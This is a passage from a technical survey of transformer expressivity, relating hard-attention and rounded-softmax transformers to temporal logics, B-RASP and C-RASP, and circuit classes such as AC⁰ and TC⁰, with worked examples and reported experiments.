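Leftmost attention, however, cannot imitate a rightmost lookup. To read the symbol just before position i, a leftmost head would need a score that holds at i − 1 and at no earlier position. For i = 2, the score must hold at position 1, but then position 1 is also the leftmost match for i = 3, where the head should select position 2.

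The matching logic is LTL with only the operator "previously φ" (φ held at some earlier position). A leftmost lookup translates into this formula:

```
previously (S ∧ ¬previously S ∧ V)  ∨  (¬previously S ∧ D)
```

The condition "S ∧ ¬previously S" picks out the first S in the string, which is the same position for every later i. The target of a rightmost lookup moves as i advances, and describing it requires the operator "since".

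Jerad and colleagues also show that a leftmost head's choice depends only on the list of distinct past vectors in order of first appearance, because repeats never change which vector it selects. With two letters, only five such lists are possible for a first-layer head: empty, a, b, ab and ba. Reading more symbols can lengthen the list but cannot shorten or reorder it.

The flip-flop language, whose strings have b as their last symbol other than e, illustrates this limitation. At the final e of both `abe` and `abae`, the list is ab, although only `abe` is in the language. More layers can separate these two strings, but no fixed number of layers can handle arbitrarily long alternations of a and b. Jerad and colleagues suggest that this may explain why trained transformers struggle with flip-flop tasks, as Liu and colleagues found in 2023, and why positional encodings that favour recent tokens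 are successful. They ran no experiments to test either idea.

A smaller detail, the position where the answer is read, also matters. Yang and colleagues read it at the last symbol, while Li and Cotterell read it at an extra token after the end of the string. A formula evaluated at the last symbol can test whether that symbol is a b, but at the end token it can only test what occurred earlier. With "previously" alone, the set of strings that end in b is therefore definable under the first convention but not the second. The flip-flop language is not definable under either.

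### Positional encodings

Yang and colleagues proved that adding a positional encoding to the transformer has the same effect as adding one-place numerical predicates to LTL, provided the encoding takes only finitely many values across all positions and string lengths. These predicates are statements about a position that do not depend on the symbols in the string, such as "this position is even". With such an encoding, the transformer still produces only finitely many different vectors, so it can still be translated into B-RASP.

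The original 2017 transformer encoded position i with values of the form sin(2πfi) and cos(2πfi) for several frequencies f. If every f is rational, the values repeat. With f = 1/2, the cosine is −1 at odd positions and 1 at even ones. A transformer can then recognise `(aa)*`, which is not star-free, by checking that the last position is even and that every symbol is an a.

Masked hard-attention transformers with rational sinusoidal encodings recognise exactly the regular languages in AC⁰. They still cannot recognise PARITY, because it depends on the number of 1s and not on their positions. The theorem does not quite cover the original transformer design, whose frequencies were not all rational.

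Yang and colleagues also allow any position encoding with finitely many values, even one that depends on the string's length. The matching logic is then LTL with all one-place numerical predicates. One of these predicates marks the middle position of the string, which lets LTL define the set of strings of the form #aᵐ#bᵐ#. The formula requires a # at the start, middle and end, with only a's between the first two and only b's between the last two.

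This language is not regular, and the class even contains undecidable languages, because an encoding could mark the last position exactly when the string's length belongs to some undecidable set of numbers. A theorem about arbitrary encodings is therefore of little use for determining what a transformer with an ordinary encoding can do.

Masking is still necessary. In a long enough string, some positions must share an encoding value, and Yang and colleagues argue that an unmasked transformer therefore cannot recognise even `a*b*`.

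### Softmax attention with every step rounded

Li and Cotterell (2025) show that softmax transformers that round every number, even the sums inside attention, recognise exactly the languages definable in LTL with "previously" as its only temporal operator. Transformers with leftmost hard attention match the same logic.

The proof has to deal with two sums. The first is the softmax denominator, which adds positive numbers. Adding a positive number and rounding never lowers the total, and the total has only finitely many possible values, so it can change only a limited number of times. A formula therefore needs to count only up to a fixed limit to track it, which "previously" can do. For example, "previously (φ ∧ previously φ)" is true when φ has held at least twice.

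The second sum adds the weighted value vectors. Its terms may be negative, so the total can go up and down. But the weights sum to at most about 1, and any weight too small for the number format becomes zero. For example, if the smallest positive number is 1/8, a head can spread its weight over at most eight positions. The sum therefore has a bounded number of nonzero terms, so counting to a fixed limit is enough again. A transformer that doesn't round the sums inside attention has no such limit and matches C-RASP instead.

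Vanishing weights also complicate the other direction, from formulas to transformers. To compute "previously ψ", a head can attend equally to all earlier positions where ψ holds. If there are too many of them, every weight rounds to zero and the head wrongly reports that there are none. Li and Cotterell repair this with a second layer. In their example, a head can cover only one position:

```
ψ                       1  0  1  0  1
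first head              0  1  1  0  0
ψ and first head        0  0  1  0  0
second head             0  0  0  1  1
either head             0  1  1  1  1
```

The first head fails at positions 4 and 5, where there are two earlier matches. The third row marks the positions where ψ holds and the first head works. These positions are always few enough for a second head to find reliably. Combining the two heads gives the correct answer at every position.

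Li and Cotterell prove the same equivalence for average-hard attention. Transformers that round every step recognise the same languages with softmax, average-hard or leftmost hard attention, and more languages with rightmost hard attention. Jerad and colleagues point out that this order reverses with unlimited precision, where average-hard attention is stronger than unique-hard attention.

### What "previously" can define

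An automaton is partially ordered if it never returns to a state after leaving it, though it may stay in a state for several symbols. Li and Cotterell proved that "previously" alone defines a regular language exactly when the smallest automaton for the language is partially ordered. The automaton for "begins with b" is partially ordered because it changes state at the first symbol and then stays there. The automaton for `(ab)*` is not, because it returns to its starting state after each `ab`.

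In algebraic terms, "previously" defines exactly the regular languages whose syntactic monoids are R-trivial. Two strings count as equal if swapping one for the other inside a longer string never changes whether that string belongs to the language. The resulting classes, with concatenation as the operation, form the language's syntactic monoid. The monoid is R-trivial if appending symbols can never lead from one class to a different class and back again.

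The proof shows why the logic cannot define `(ab)*`. A formula that nests "previously" at most K times cannot distinguish the string of K copies of `ab`, which belongs to the language, from the same string with one more `a` at the end, which does not.

In their test of the theory on strings longer than those in training, Li and Cotterell trained five-layer transformers with vectors of 64 numbers for a million steps. They used five random seeds and three learning rates for each language. Results for eight of the twelve languages were:

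| Language | Definable with "previously" | Best accuracy (%) | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with b | Yes | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Contains an a and, somewhere later, a b | Yes | 100.0 | 98.3 |
| Contains an a | Yes | 100.0 | 88.8 |
| Ends with b | No | 64.8 | 57.3 |
| Contains an a immediately followed by a b | No | 62.1 | 57.9 |
| `(ab)*` | No | 87.7 | 71.5 |
| Some a's, then equally many b's | No | 83.3 | 53.6 |
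| PARITY | No | 52.1 | 50.6 |

The transformers learned the language "begins with b" but not its mirror image, "ends with b", even though an automaton needs very few states for either. A lack of training data cannot explain this, because an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) reached 100 percent in at least one run on every language.

The failure on equal numbers of a's and b's is harder to interpret. C-RASP can define that language, and a 2020 study reported that transformers recognise a similar one with three letters. Li and Cotterell suggest that their longer test strings may explain the difference.

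They also trained transformers to predict the next symbol and tried to read the automaton's current state from the network's internal vectors. A linear classifier could separate the states for two languages with partially ordered automata. For a third language, whose automaton is not partially ordered, the states overlapped, and even a nonlinear classifier could not separate them perfectly. The transformer's best run on this language still predicted an allowed next symbol 98.3 percent of the time.

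### Local attention

Many models restrict some heads to a sliding window of recent tokens to save computation. Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, proved that such a head adds expressive power when other heads can see the whole past, even though it sees fewer tokens than they do. They again assume softmax attention with every step rounded, strict masking and no positional encodings.

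A head that attends only to the preceding token adds the operator "yesterday φ", which is true if φ held at the previous position. Global heads alone can detect that an a and a b occurred, but not that they were adjacent. Local heads alone can detect adjacency, but after a fixed number of layers their output depends on only a fixed number of final symbols. They recognise exactly the definite languages, in which membership depends only on the last m symbols for some fixed m. So of the two types, only global heads can recognise "begins with a" and only local heads can recognise "ends with a".

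A model with both kinds of head can combine the operators. The formula "previously (Q_b ∧ yesterday Q_a)" is true when the string contains `ab` as adjacent symbols. A formula can also forbid `aa` and `bb` and check the first and last symbols, which defines `(ab)*`. The combined operators still cannot define Dyck-1 of depth 2. Reading `ab` returns the automaton to the same depth whether it started at depth 0 or depth 1, so after a long run of `ab`, a formula with these operators may be unable to distinguish the two depths.

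Wider windows add less power than a one-token window. A head with a two-token window can detect whether φ held at either of the last two positions, but not at which one. In a long alternation of a's and b's, the window always holds one of each, so the model cannot determine which came last. If the model also has each position's remainder modulo some number at least as large as the window, it can single out the preceding token, and the disadvantage disappears. However, a model with one-token windows may need up to k layers to compute what one head with a k-token window can.

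The experiments used the same lengths and numbers of runs as in 2025. For models without positional encodings, the table gives the longest length, up to 500, through which the best run made no errors. In the mixed models, half the heads were local.

| Language | One-token window only | Global only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with a | 500 | 74 | 500 |
| Begins with a | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Contains `ab` as adjacent symbols | 0 | 85 | 500 |
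| `(ab)*` | 0 | 132 | 500 |
| Dyck-1 of depth 2 | 0 | 320 | 126 |

Scores of 500 occur only where the theory predicts them. The partial scores are less informative. On Dyck-1 of depth 2, which no model in the table should recognise, the global model scored higher than the mixed one. The global model's best accuracy was 99.8 percent, compared with 83.4 percent for the global model in the 2025 paper, so near misses depend heavily on the training setup.

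Models with only global heads still failed on "ends with a" when given positional encodings. Their best accuracy was 57 percent with rotary encodings (which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position) and 52 percent with sinusoidal ones.

Models with rotary encodings and only four-token windows scored 100 percent on Dyck-1 of depth 2 at every test length, which seems to contradict the theory. These models cannot have recognised the language, because the output of five such layers depends on at most the last 20 symbols. The test set must have lacked invalid strings whose last 20 symbols look valid.

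Li and Cotterell also trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 small on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text. Mixed models with a one-token window had the lowest perplexity (a measure of prediction error) under all three positional encodings tested, improving on global-only models by 69.7, 15.2 and 11.5 points. Li and Cotterell describe this as a sanity check. With so little training data, a built-in preference for nearby words could help even if the extra expressive power did not matter.

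### From architecture to logic

Unless otherwise noted, the transformers in this table use strict future masking and no positional encodings. Those with rounded softmax give their answer at an end token.

| Architecture | Logic | Language class | Recognises | Does not recognise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard attention, rightmost ties | LTL | Star-free | `(ab)*` | `(aa)*` |
| Hard attention, non-strict masking | LTL with non-strict "since" and "until" | Stutter-invariant star-free | `(a⁺b⁺)*` | `(ab)*` |
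| Hard attention, leftmost ties only | LTL with only "previously" | R-trivial | Begins with b | Flip-flop |
| Hard attention, rational sinusoidal encodings | LTL with positions modulo fixed numbers | Regular languages in AC⁰ | `(aa)*` | PARITY |
| Hard attention, any encodings with finitely many values | LTL with all one-place numerical predicates | Includes non-regular languages | Equal blocks of a's and b's separated by # | PARITY |
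| Softmax or average-hard attention, every step rounded | LTL with only "previously" | R-trivial | Begins with b | `(ab)*` |
| Rounded softmax, one-token windows only | LTL with only "yesterday" | Definite | Ends with b | Begins with b |
| Rounded softmax, global heads and one-token windows | LTL with "previously" and "yesterday" | Locally R-trivial | `(ab)*` | Dyck-1 of depth 2 |

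## What does counting RASP compute, and which transformers match it?

C-RASP counts the positions so far at which a condition holds, whereas B-RASP looks up a single position. C-RASP matches softmax transformers that round everything except the sums inside attention.

### The definition

A C-RASP program is a list of operations. Each one computes a value at every position from the symbols and the values before it. Some values are truth values, and others are counts, which are whole numbers and may be negative. Yang and Chiang allow these operations:

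| Result | Operation | Written |
|---|---|---|
| Truth value | Whether position i holds an a | `Q_a(i)` |
| Truth value | NOT, AND | `¬P(i)`, `P(i) ∧ R(i)` |
| Truth value | Comparison of two counts | `C(i) ≤ D(i)` |
| Count | Number of positions up to i where P holds | `#[j ≤ i] P(j)` |
| Count | Sum, difference | `C(i) + D(i)`, `C(i) − D(i)` |
| Count | C if P holds at i, otherwise D | `P(i) ? C(i) : D(i)` |
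| Count | Minimum, maximum | `min(C(i), D(i))`, `max(C(i), D(i))` |
| Either | The constant 1 | `1` |

Counting is the only operation that moves information between positions. The count at position i includes i itself, as in non-strict future masking. The last operation must produce a truth value, and the program accepts a string if this value is true at the last position. OR, <, =, and whole-number constants other than those listed are shorthand for combinations of the listed operations. A program can compute each position's number without positional encoding, because `#[j ≤ i] 1` equals i.

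The logic TL[#] expresses the same computations, each as a single formula. A formula is a symbol test, a comparison of two terms, or a combination of formulas using NOT and AND. A term is the constant 1, a count #[φ], or a sum of terms. TL[#] has no conditionals, minimum, or maximum, and it needs no subtraction because a subtracted term can be added to the other side of the comparison instead.

The depth of a formula is the deepest nesting of # within it. So #[Q_a] < #[Q_b] has depth 1, and #[ #[Q_a] < #[Q_b] ] = 0 has depth 2. Arithmetic and Boolean operations do not add depth.

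C-RASP gets most of its power from comparing one count with another. Programs in its positive fragment can only add counts and compare the total with a constant, and *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that these programs express nothing beyond LTL with "previously".

### Balanced brackets

With descriptive names, Yang and Chiang's program for Dyck-1 reads:

```
opens(i)      := #[j ≤ i] open(j)
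closes(i)     := #[j ≤ i] close(j)
excess(i)     := opens(i) < closes(i)
violations(i) := #[j ≤ i] excess(j)
accept(i)     := violations(i) = 0 ∧ opens(i) = closes(i)
```

On `(())`, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones, and the totals are equal at the end:

```
              (  (  )  )
opens         1  2  2  2
closes        0  0  1  2
excess        0  0  0  0
violations    0  0  0  0
accept        0  0  0  1
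```

The totals are also equal at the end of `())(`, but the program rejects it:

```
              (  )  )  (
opens         1  1  1  2
closes        0  1  2  2
excess        0  0  1  0
violations    0  0  1  1
accept        0  1  0  0
```

At position 3 there are two closing brackets and only one opening bracket. The next bracket makes the totals equal again, so `excess` returns to 0, but `violations` stays at 1. A count of violations can never go down, so the program uses it to remember that an error occurred. (The 1 in the last row at position 2 is correct, because the string up to there is `()`.)

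The strongest earlier lower bound for softmax transformers used a counting logic whose sentences all translate into TL[#] formulas of depth 1. Yang and Chiang show that this logic cannot define Dyck-1. For every sentence of the logic, there is a distance M such that swapping two symbols M positions apart never changes the sentence's truth value. In a string of M opening brackets followed by M closing ones, the last opening bracket and the last closing one are M positions apart. Swapping them makes the string unbalanced, because it now ends in an opening bracket, but the sentence's truth value stays the same.

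### Equal blocks of three letters

The language aⁿbⁿcⁿ contains the strings with some number of a's, then equally many b's, then equally many c's. A program for it has to check both the order and the totals:

```
num_a(i)  := #[j ≤ i] Q_a(j)
num_b(i)  := #[j ≤ i] Q_b(j)
num_c(i)  := #[j ≤ i] Q_c(j)
a_ok(i)   := Q_a(i) ∧ num_b(i) + num_c(i) = 0
b_ok(i)   := Q_b(i) ∧ num_c(i) = 0
num_aok(i) := #[j ≤ i] a_ok(j)
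num_bok(i) := #[j ≤ i] b_ok(j)
accept(i) := num_aok(i) = num_a(i) ∧ num_bok(i) = num_b(i)
             ∧ num_a(i) = num_b(i) ∧ num_b(i) = num_c(i)
```

An `a` is in order if no `b` or `c` comes before it, and a `b` is in order if no `c` comes before it. The program counts the `a`s and `b`s that are in order and requires these counts to equal the full counts. In `abcabc`, each letter occurs twice, so the totals match. However, the second `a` comes after a `b`, so `num_aok` is 1 while `num_a` is 2, and the program rejects the string.

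A pushdown automaton (a finite automaton with a stack) can recognise Dyck-2, the language of balanced strings with two types of bracket, but not aⁿbⁿcⁿ. C-RASP can recognise aⁿbⁿcⁿ but not Dyck-2. Counting each type of bracket separately does not detect the error in `([)]`, where the two pairs cross.

Altabaa and colleagues prove that C-RASP can handle several bracket types if the nesting depth has a fixed limit. A program can then count each type separately at each level. In `([)]`, the first closing bracket is a round one at level 2, where no round bracket has opened, so it counts as a violation. Without a depth limit, this method would need a new set of counts for every level, but a program has only a fixed number of lines.

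### Why C-RASP and TL[#] are equivalent

To turn a formula into a program, one writes each subformula and term as its own line. To turn a program into a formula, one replaces each name in the last line with its definition until only symbol tests, counts, comparisons and Boolean operations remain. The only program operations that TL[#] lacks are conditionals, minimum and maximum. Counts can affect acceptance only through comparisons, so one only needs to remove these operations from comparisons.

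Yang and Chiang do this by splitting into cases. For a conditional, the two cases are that P holds and that it does not:

```
(P ? A : B) ≤ C    becomes    (P ∧ A ≤ C) ∨ (¬P ∧ B ≤ C)
min(A, B) ≤ C      becomes    (A ≤ B ∧ A ≤ C) ∨ (B ≤ A ∧ B ≤ C)
```

The maximum works like the minimum, with the test between A and B reversed. If a conditional is part of a longer sum, the rest of the sum appears in both cases. Each split can double the length of the comparison, but it never puts one count inside another, so the depth stays the same.

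Programmers may also want to count positions j that stand in some relation to position i. The RASP histogram program, for example, counts the positions that hold the same symbol as position i. Over the alphabet {a, b}, the version with future masking would be:

```
same(i) := #[j ≤ i] ( (Q_a(i) ∧ Q_a(j)) ∨ (Q_b(i) ∧ Q_b(j)) )
```

C-RASP does not allow this line, because the condition inside a count may depend only on j. But if position i holds an a, the line counts a's, and otherwise it counts b's:

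```
same(i) := Q_a(i) ? num_a(i) : num_b(i)
```

On `abaa` both versions give 1, 1, 2, 3. Yang and Chiang prove that this works for any Boolean condition on the truth values at i and j. They write the condition as an OR of ANDs and split each AND into a part about i and a part about j. Each AND contributes the number of positions that satisfy its j-part if its i-part is true at i, and 0 otherwise. When two ANDs can be true for the same pair of positions, the program adds their counts and subtracts the number of pairs that satisfy both.

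### From counts to attention

Yang and Chiang compile a TL[#] formula into a softmax transformer one nesting level at a time. Formulas without counts depend only on the current symbol, so their truth values can go directly into the embedding. Each further level takes one layer.

The attention head's queries and keys are all zero, so every score is 0 and softmax gives every visible position the same weight. Since a start symbol comes before the string, position i attends to i + 1 positions, each with weight 1/(i + 1). If the value is 1 where φ holds and 0 elsewhere, including at the start symbol, the head returns C(i)/(i + 1), where C(i) is the count #[φ] at position i. All the counts at a given level use the same weights, so one head can compute them in different coordinates.

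Another coordinate is 1 at the start symbol and 0 everywhere else, so its average is 1/(i + 1). Multiplying this average by any constant c gives c/(i + 1), which represents the number c on the same scale as the counts.

The head returns fractions, but the program has to compare whole numbers. Earlier constructions recovered the counts themselves with special position embeddings or a nonstandard form of layer normalisation. This is unnecessary for comparisons, because all the fractions at position i have the same denominator. To test whether A(i) ≤ B(i), let D be B(i) − A(i). The feed-forward network computes:

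```
ReLU( (D + 1)/(i + 1) )  −  ReLU( D/(i + 1) )  −  ½ · 1/(i + 1)
```

If D is 0 or more, the first two terms differ by 1/(i + 1), so the result is ½ · 1/(i + 1). If D is −1 or less, both ReLU terms are 0 and the result is −½ · 1/(i + 1). No whole number lies between −1 and 0, so these cases cover everything. (The appendix of *Counting Like Transformers* shifts D by ½ instead of 1, which fails when the two counts are equal.)

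The construction stores every number x as the pair (−x, x) so that layer normalisation doesn't affect the comparison. The coordinates at each position then always have mean zero, so normalisation only multiplies them all by the same positive factor, which preserves their signs and order.

The feed-forward network also reduces all other coordinates at position i to ±½ · 1/(i + 1), according to their sign. Every coordinate then has the same absolute value, and normalisation turns each one into exactly 1 or −1. A true formula is stored as (−1, 1) and a false one as (1, −1). This step preserves earlier truth values but erases the counts, by which point the layer has already made every comparison that uses them.

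### A worked example

The formula for Dyck-1 has depth 2, so it compiles into two layers. On `())(`, the first layer tests whether closes ≤ opens. The table shows the positive half of each pair:

```
                        (     )     )     (
weight 1/(i+1)         1/2   1/3   1/4   1/5
opens/(i+1)            1/2   1/3   1/4   2/5
closes/(i+1)            0    1/3   2/4   2/5
difference             1/2    0   −1/4    0
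feed-forward output    1/4   1/6  −1/8   1/10
after normalisation     1     1    −1     1
excess                 −1    −1     1    −1
```

At position 3, for example, D is −1, so both ReLU terms are 0 and the output is −½ × 1/4 = −1/8. The last row is the negation of the row above it and marks the violation at position 3. The first layer also tests whether the two totals are equal, which they are at position 4.

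The second layer counts the violations. At position 4, the head averages the value of `excess` at the start symbol and the four brackets and gets (−1 − 1 − 1 + 1 − 1)/5 = −3/5. Because the layer stores false as −1 instead of 0, the network adds 1 and halves the result to get 1/5, which is one violation divided by five positions.

The formula requires zero violations, so D is 0 − 1 = −1. The output is −1/10, which means false, so the transformer rejects the string. On `(())`, the average is −1, which becomes a count of 0. D is therefore 0, the output is 1/10, and the transformer accepts.

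The number of coordinates depends on the length of the program. In *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) put the width at two coordinates per variable plus a constant, so a Dyck-1 program with nine variables would need 18 plus that constant. They suggest that an encoding in which variables share coordinates might need fewer.

A compiled program can also generate strings. Yang and Chiang add a truth value for each symbol that is true when that symbol may come next. They also add a final linear layer that gives all the allowed symbols the same high probability. In Dyck-1, an opening bracket may always come next, a closing bracket may come next if opens > closes, and the string may end if `accept` is true.

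### From attention back to counts

In the converse direction, the transformer must use fixed precision, so each of its activations has a fixed number of bits. For each bit of each coordinate, the translation has one formula that is true at position i exactly when that bit is 1 there. For the embedding, the formula lists the symbols whose embedding has a 1 in that bit. Truth tables replace the feed-forward networks and layer normalisation, as in the translation to B-RASP.

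An attention head computes a quotient of two sums over the visible positions:

```
sum of exp(q_i · k_j) · v_j,   divided by   sum of exp(q_i · k_j)
```

The terms depend on both i and j. But the query q_i has only finitely many possible values, so the formula treats each value as a separate case, as in the count over pairs. Once the query is fixed, each term depends only on j.

TL[#] can then add the terms by counting bits. Suppose the terms at three positions are 3, 1 and 2, which are 11, 01 and 10 in binary. Two of them have a 1 in the ones place and two have a 1 in the twos place, so the sum is 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 6. In general, the sum takes one count per bit, each multiplied by its place value, however many positions there are. If the terms can be negative, the product for the sign bit is subtracted.

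The last step is to divide one sum by the other. Yang and Chiang test each possible result separately. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* uses binary long division. To divide 6 by 4, the formula first checks whether 6 ≥ 4. This is true, so the ones bit is 1 and the remainder is 2. The formula then checks whether 2 is at least half of 4. This is also true, so the next bit is 1 and the result is 1.1 in binary, or 1.5. Each bit needs only a comparison and a conditional subtraction, and neither adds depth, so a layer adds only one level of counting.

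With additional predicates for the remainder of a position modulo a fixed number, Yang and Chiang's translation also covers transformers with sinusoidal encodings.

### The precision gap

The two translations of 2024 do not match C-RASP exactly to one kind of transformer, because only the translation from transformers to programs assumes fixed precision. The translation from programs to transformers needs the number 1/(i + 1) at every position i, and no fixed number of bits can represent all these fractions. For instance, if the transformer stores only multiples of 1/8 and rounds down, 1/(i + 1) becomes 0 from position 8 onwards. Together, the translations showed that C-RASP recognises at least as much as fixed-precision transformers and at most as much as transformers with unlimited precision.

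Li and Cotterell showed that a transformer that rounds every step matches only LTL with "previously", because small attention weights round to zero on long strings. Rounding every step would therefore not have closed the gap.

Yang and colleagues therefore don't round the numbers that grow with the string length n or shrink like 1/n. Their transformer rounds each exponential and each product of an exponential with a value. It then sums the products and the exponentials exactly, divides the first sum by the second, and rounds the quotient. Because it divides only after summing, it never computes or rounds the individual attention weights.

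With this definition, Yang and colleagues prove that a TL[#] formula of depth k defines a language if and only if some fixed-precision transformer with k layers recognises it, provided that the transformer reads a start symbol before each string. The transformers use future masking and no positional encodings. Because the formula's depth matches the number of layers, they could use the logic to prove that some languages need more layers than others.

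The translation from transformers to formulas described above already fits this definition. The translation from formulas to transformers needs a change because the quotient is still rounded. If a head returned opens/(i + 1) and closes/(i + 1) separately, two different fractions could round to the same number on a long string, and no later step could recover the difference. The new construction therefore does the subtraction inside the head. For Dyck-1, an opening bracket has the value 1, a closing bracket −1 and the start symbol 0, so the head returns (opens − closes)/(i + 1). When a formula compares a count with a constant, the constant goes into the value at the start symbol.

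Only the sign of this result matters, and rounding preserves it because the definition always rounds down. Suppose again that the transformer stores multiples of 1/8. After 9 opening and 10 closing brackets, the exact average is −1/20, which rounds down to −1/8. After 10 of each, the average is 0, so the feed-forward network can distinguish the two cases. Rounding to the nearest multiple would turn both averages into 0, and the construction would fail.

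### How far this is from real hardware

Real models use 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point numbers, whose arithmetic is inexact. An exact sum over n positions needs about log₂ n more bits than its terms, or about 20 more for a million tokens, so no fixed format has enough bits for every n. When 1 is added repeatedly in the standard 16-bit format, the total stops growing at 2,048, because the format cannot represent 2,049 and rounds it back down. In the 32-bit format, this happens at 16,777,216.

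The order of addition also matters on real hardware. Li and Cotterell point out that rounded addition, unlike exact addition, is not associative, so adding the same numbers in a different order inside softmax can change the result. Floating-point arithmetic also usually rounds to the nearest number by default, not down.

Floating-point numbers can represent smaller fractions than the fixed-point numbers in these proofs. Even in the 16-bit format, equal attention weights would not round to zero until about 33 million positions were visible. For a 32-bit model that reads a few thousand tokens, it is therefore more accurate to assume exact sums than to assume that weights round to zero. On long enough strings, the second assumption becomes more accurate, because a machine with a fixed number of bits can count only up to some limit. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition differs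 subtly from both real-valued softmax transformers and the fixed-precision transformers of earlier papers.

### Equal depth, unequal size

The two halves of the theorem let us translate any transformer of this kind into a formula, then compile the formula into a transformer whose heads all use uniform attention. Both transformers recognise the same language with the same number of layers. At fixed precision and without positional encodings, transformers therefore recognise the same languages whether or not their attention depends on content.

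It can, however, save a lot of space. The translation into a formula treats every possible query as a separate case, and Yang and Chiang estimate that the formula's size is exponential in the product of the number of bits per coordinate and the number of coordinates. With 16 bits and 64 coordinates, the size is on the order of 2¹⁰²⁴.

Altabaa and colleagues prove that some exponential growth is unavoidable. They construct a family of retrieval tasks, with a size parameter m, that require finding the key that matches a query. One softmax head can solve the task with width proportional to m. Every C-RASP program for it has size at least on the order of 2^m/m. A transformer with only uniform attention needs width at least on the order of 2^m/(L(p + m)), where L is its number of layers and p its number of bits. For m = 20, ignoring constant factors, these bounds are about 52,000 for the C-RASP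 program and 14,600 for a uniform-attention transformer with two layers and 16 bits.

The same difference appeared when they trained both kinds of transformer on these tasks. On many tasks in their wider set, models with uniform attention handled inputs longer than those in training substantially worse than the best models with ordinary attention did.

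## Where do these dialects sit among circuit classes?

B-RASP lies inside AC⁰. C-RASP lies inside TC⁰ but not inside AC⁰, and it does not contain every language in AC⁰. Transformers with more precision, position numbers or extra tokens recognize some languages that C-RASP cannot express, and some of them match AC⁰ or TC⁰ exactly.

### Lookups need only AND, OR and NOT

A B-RASP program can be turned into circuits, one for each input length n. For an attention operation that selects the rightmost earlier match, the circuit has one AND gate for each pair of positions j < i. This gate outputs 1 when the score holds at j and fails at every position between j and i, so at most one of these gates outputs 1 for a given i. An OR gate then combines their outputs with the values, and a separate case covers the default. For n = 100 this takes 4,950 of these AND gates, but the number of levels is the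 same for every n. A program has a fixed number of lines, so the whole circuit has constant depth.

AC⁰ also contains languages that B-RASP cannot recognise, such as `(aa)*`. The circuit for an even input length only has to check that every symbol is an a, and the circuit for an odd length rejects everything.

B-RASP matches first-order logic with order. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) cites the known result that uniform AC⁰ matches this logic with an added predicate bit(i, j), which is true when the j-th binary digit of i is 1. With this predicate, a formula can define `(aa)*` by testing the last binary digit of the string's length n.

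### Counts need threshold gates

A comparison in C-RASP becomes a single threshold gate. To test at position i whether there are at least as many opening brackets as closing ones, the gate takes the first i symbols as input and checks whether at least half are opening brackets. If a comparison multiplies a count by 2, the gate takes each input to that count twice.

The Dyck-1 program needs one such gate at each position for `excess`. At the last position, it also needs one gate to check that there are no violations, two to check that the totals are equal, and one to combine the results. For a string of 100 brackets, that makes 104 gates, not counting NOT gates. Every C-RASP program translates into constant-depth circuits in this way, so C-RASP lies inside TC⁰.

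The number of gates grows linearly with n, whereas TC⁰ allows any polynomial number. The number of wires can grow like n², since each gate may read the whole string. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) gives the same linear bound on gates for an extended C-RASP that can also test a position's remainder modulo a fixed number and look at positions a fixed distance away.

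C-RASP recognises MAJORITY with one comparison, and MAJORITY is not in AC⁰, so C-RASP does not lie inside AC⁰.

### Why counting cannot find the latest event

The flip-flop language, `Σ*be*` over {a, b, e}, separates the classes in the other direction. It is star-free and therefore in AC⁰. Yang and Chiang suspected in 2024 that their logic and first-order logic with order were incomparable, and the flip-flop language allows a short proof that they are.

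The proof shows that for every TL[#] formula there is a string u after which the formula's value at each of the next two positions depends only on the symbol at that position. A formula that defined the flip-flop language would therefore have the same value at the end of u followed by `be` as at the end of u followed by `ae`, because both strings end in `e`. Only the first string belongs to the language, so no such formula exists.

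An example shows how to find u. Take this formula of depth 2:

```
#[ Q_e ∧ (#[Q_a] < #[Q_b]) ] < 2
```

After `bbb`, the inner comparison is true, and two more symbols cannot change that. While it remains true, the outer count rises by one at every `e` and stays the same at every `a` or `b`. After `bbbeee`, the outer count is 3, so the whole formula is false whatever follows. At that point, two more symbols still cannot make the inner comparison false.

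The general proof, which covers any number N of further positions, is by induction on depth. A formula of depth 0 depends only on the current symbol, so u can be empty. For a deeper formula, we first choose a string after which all the inner formulas depend only on the current symbol for a long stretch. Within that stretch, each a, b or e changes the difference between the two sides of an outer comparison by a fixed amount.

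The next step is to append copies of a block of a's, b's and e's. The formula has finitely many comparisons, so one can choose the block's proportions so that every difference that can change has a net change over the block. Each of these differences then moves steadily in one direction from block to block and is close to zero for only a limited number of blocks. Some block therefore ends with all of them too far from zero for the next N symbols to change their signs. The limit on the number of blocks does not depend on the earlier part of the string, so one can choose enough copies in advance.

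The same argument shows that C-RASP cannot express PARITY. If u is such a string over {0, 1}, then u followed by `01` and u followed by `11` end in the same symbol, but exactly one of them has an odd number of 1s. Since PARITY is in TC⁰, C-RASP lies strictly inside TC⁰.

### Counting in both directions

Both failures depend on future masking. Yang and colleagues also study a logic that can count later positions as well as earlier ones. Write #before[φ] for the number of positions up to the current one where φ holds, and #after[φ] for the number from the current one onwards. The logic defines PARITY and the flip-flop language like this:

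```
PARITY:     #before[ Q_1 ∧ #before[Q_1] = #after[Q_1] ] ≥ 1
Flip-flop:  #before[ Q_b ∧ #after[Q_a ∨ Q_b] = 1 ] ≥ 1
```

The PARITY formula tests whether there is a middle 1, with equally many 1s on each side. The middle 1 in `1011` is at position 3, while `1001` has no middle 1. The other formula tests whether there is a b with no a or b after it.

Yang and colleagues show that the two-way logic corresponds to TC⁰ circuits with a linear number of gates and wiring that a first-order formula can describe using only order. They also prove for the first time that deeper circuits in this class recognise more languages than shallower ones.

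### First-order logic with counting

The counting logic that gave the best lower bound before C-RASP is called FOC[+;MOD]. Chiang, Cholak and Pillay introduced it in 2023. It can state how many positions have a property and then add and compare the numbers. This formula defines MAJORITY:

```
∃x ∃y ( ∃^{=x}p Q_1(p)  ∧  ∃^{=y}p Q_0(p)  ∧  y < x )
```

The part `∃^{=x}p Q_1(p)` means that exactly x positions p hold a 1. The "+" in the logic's name allows sums such as x + y, and "MOD" allows tests of a position's remainder. A formula can therefore test whether there are as many a's at even positions as b's at odd ones, but not whether one position comes before another.

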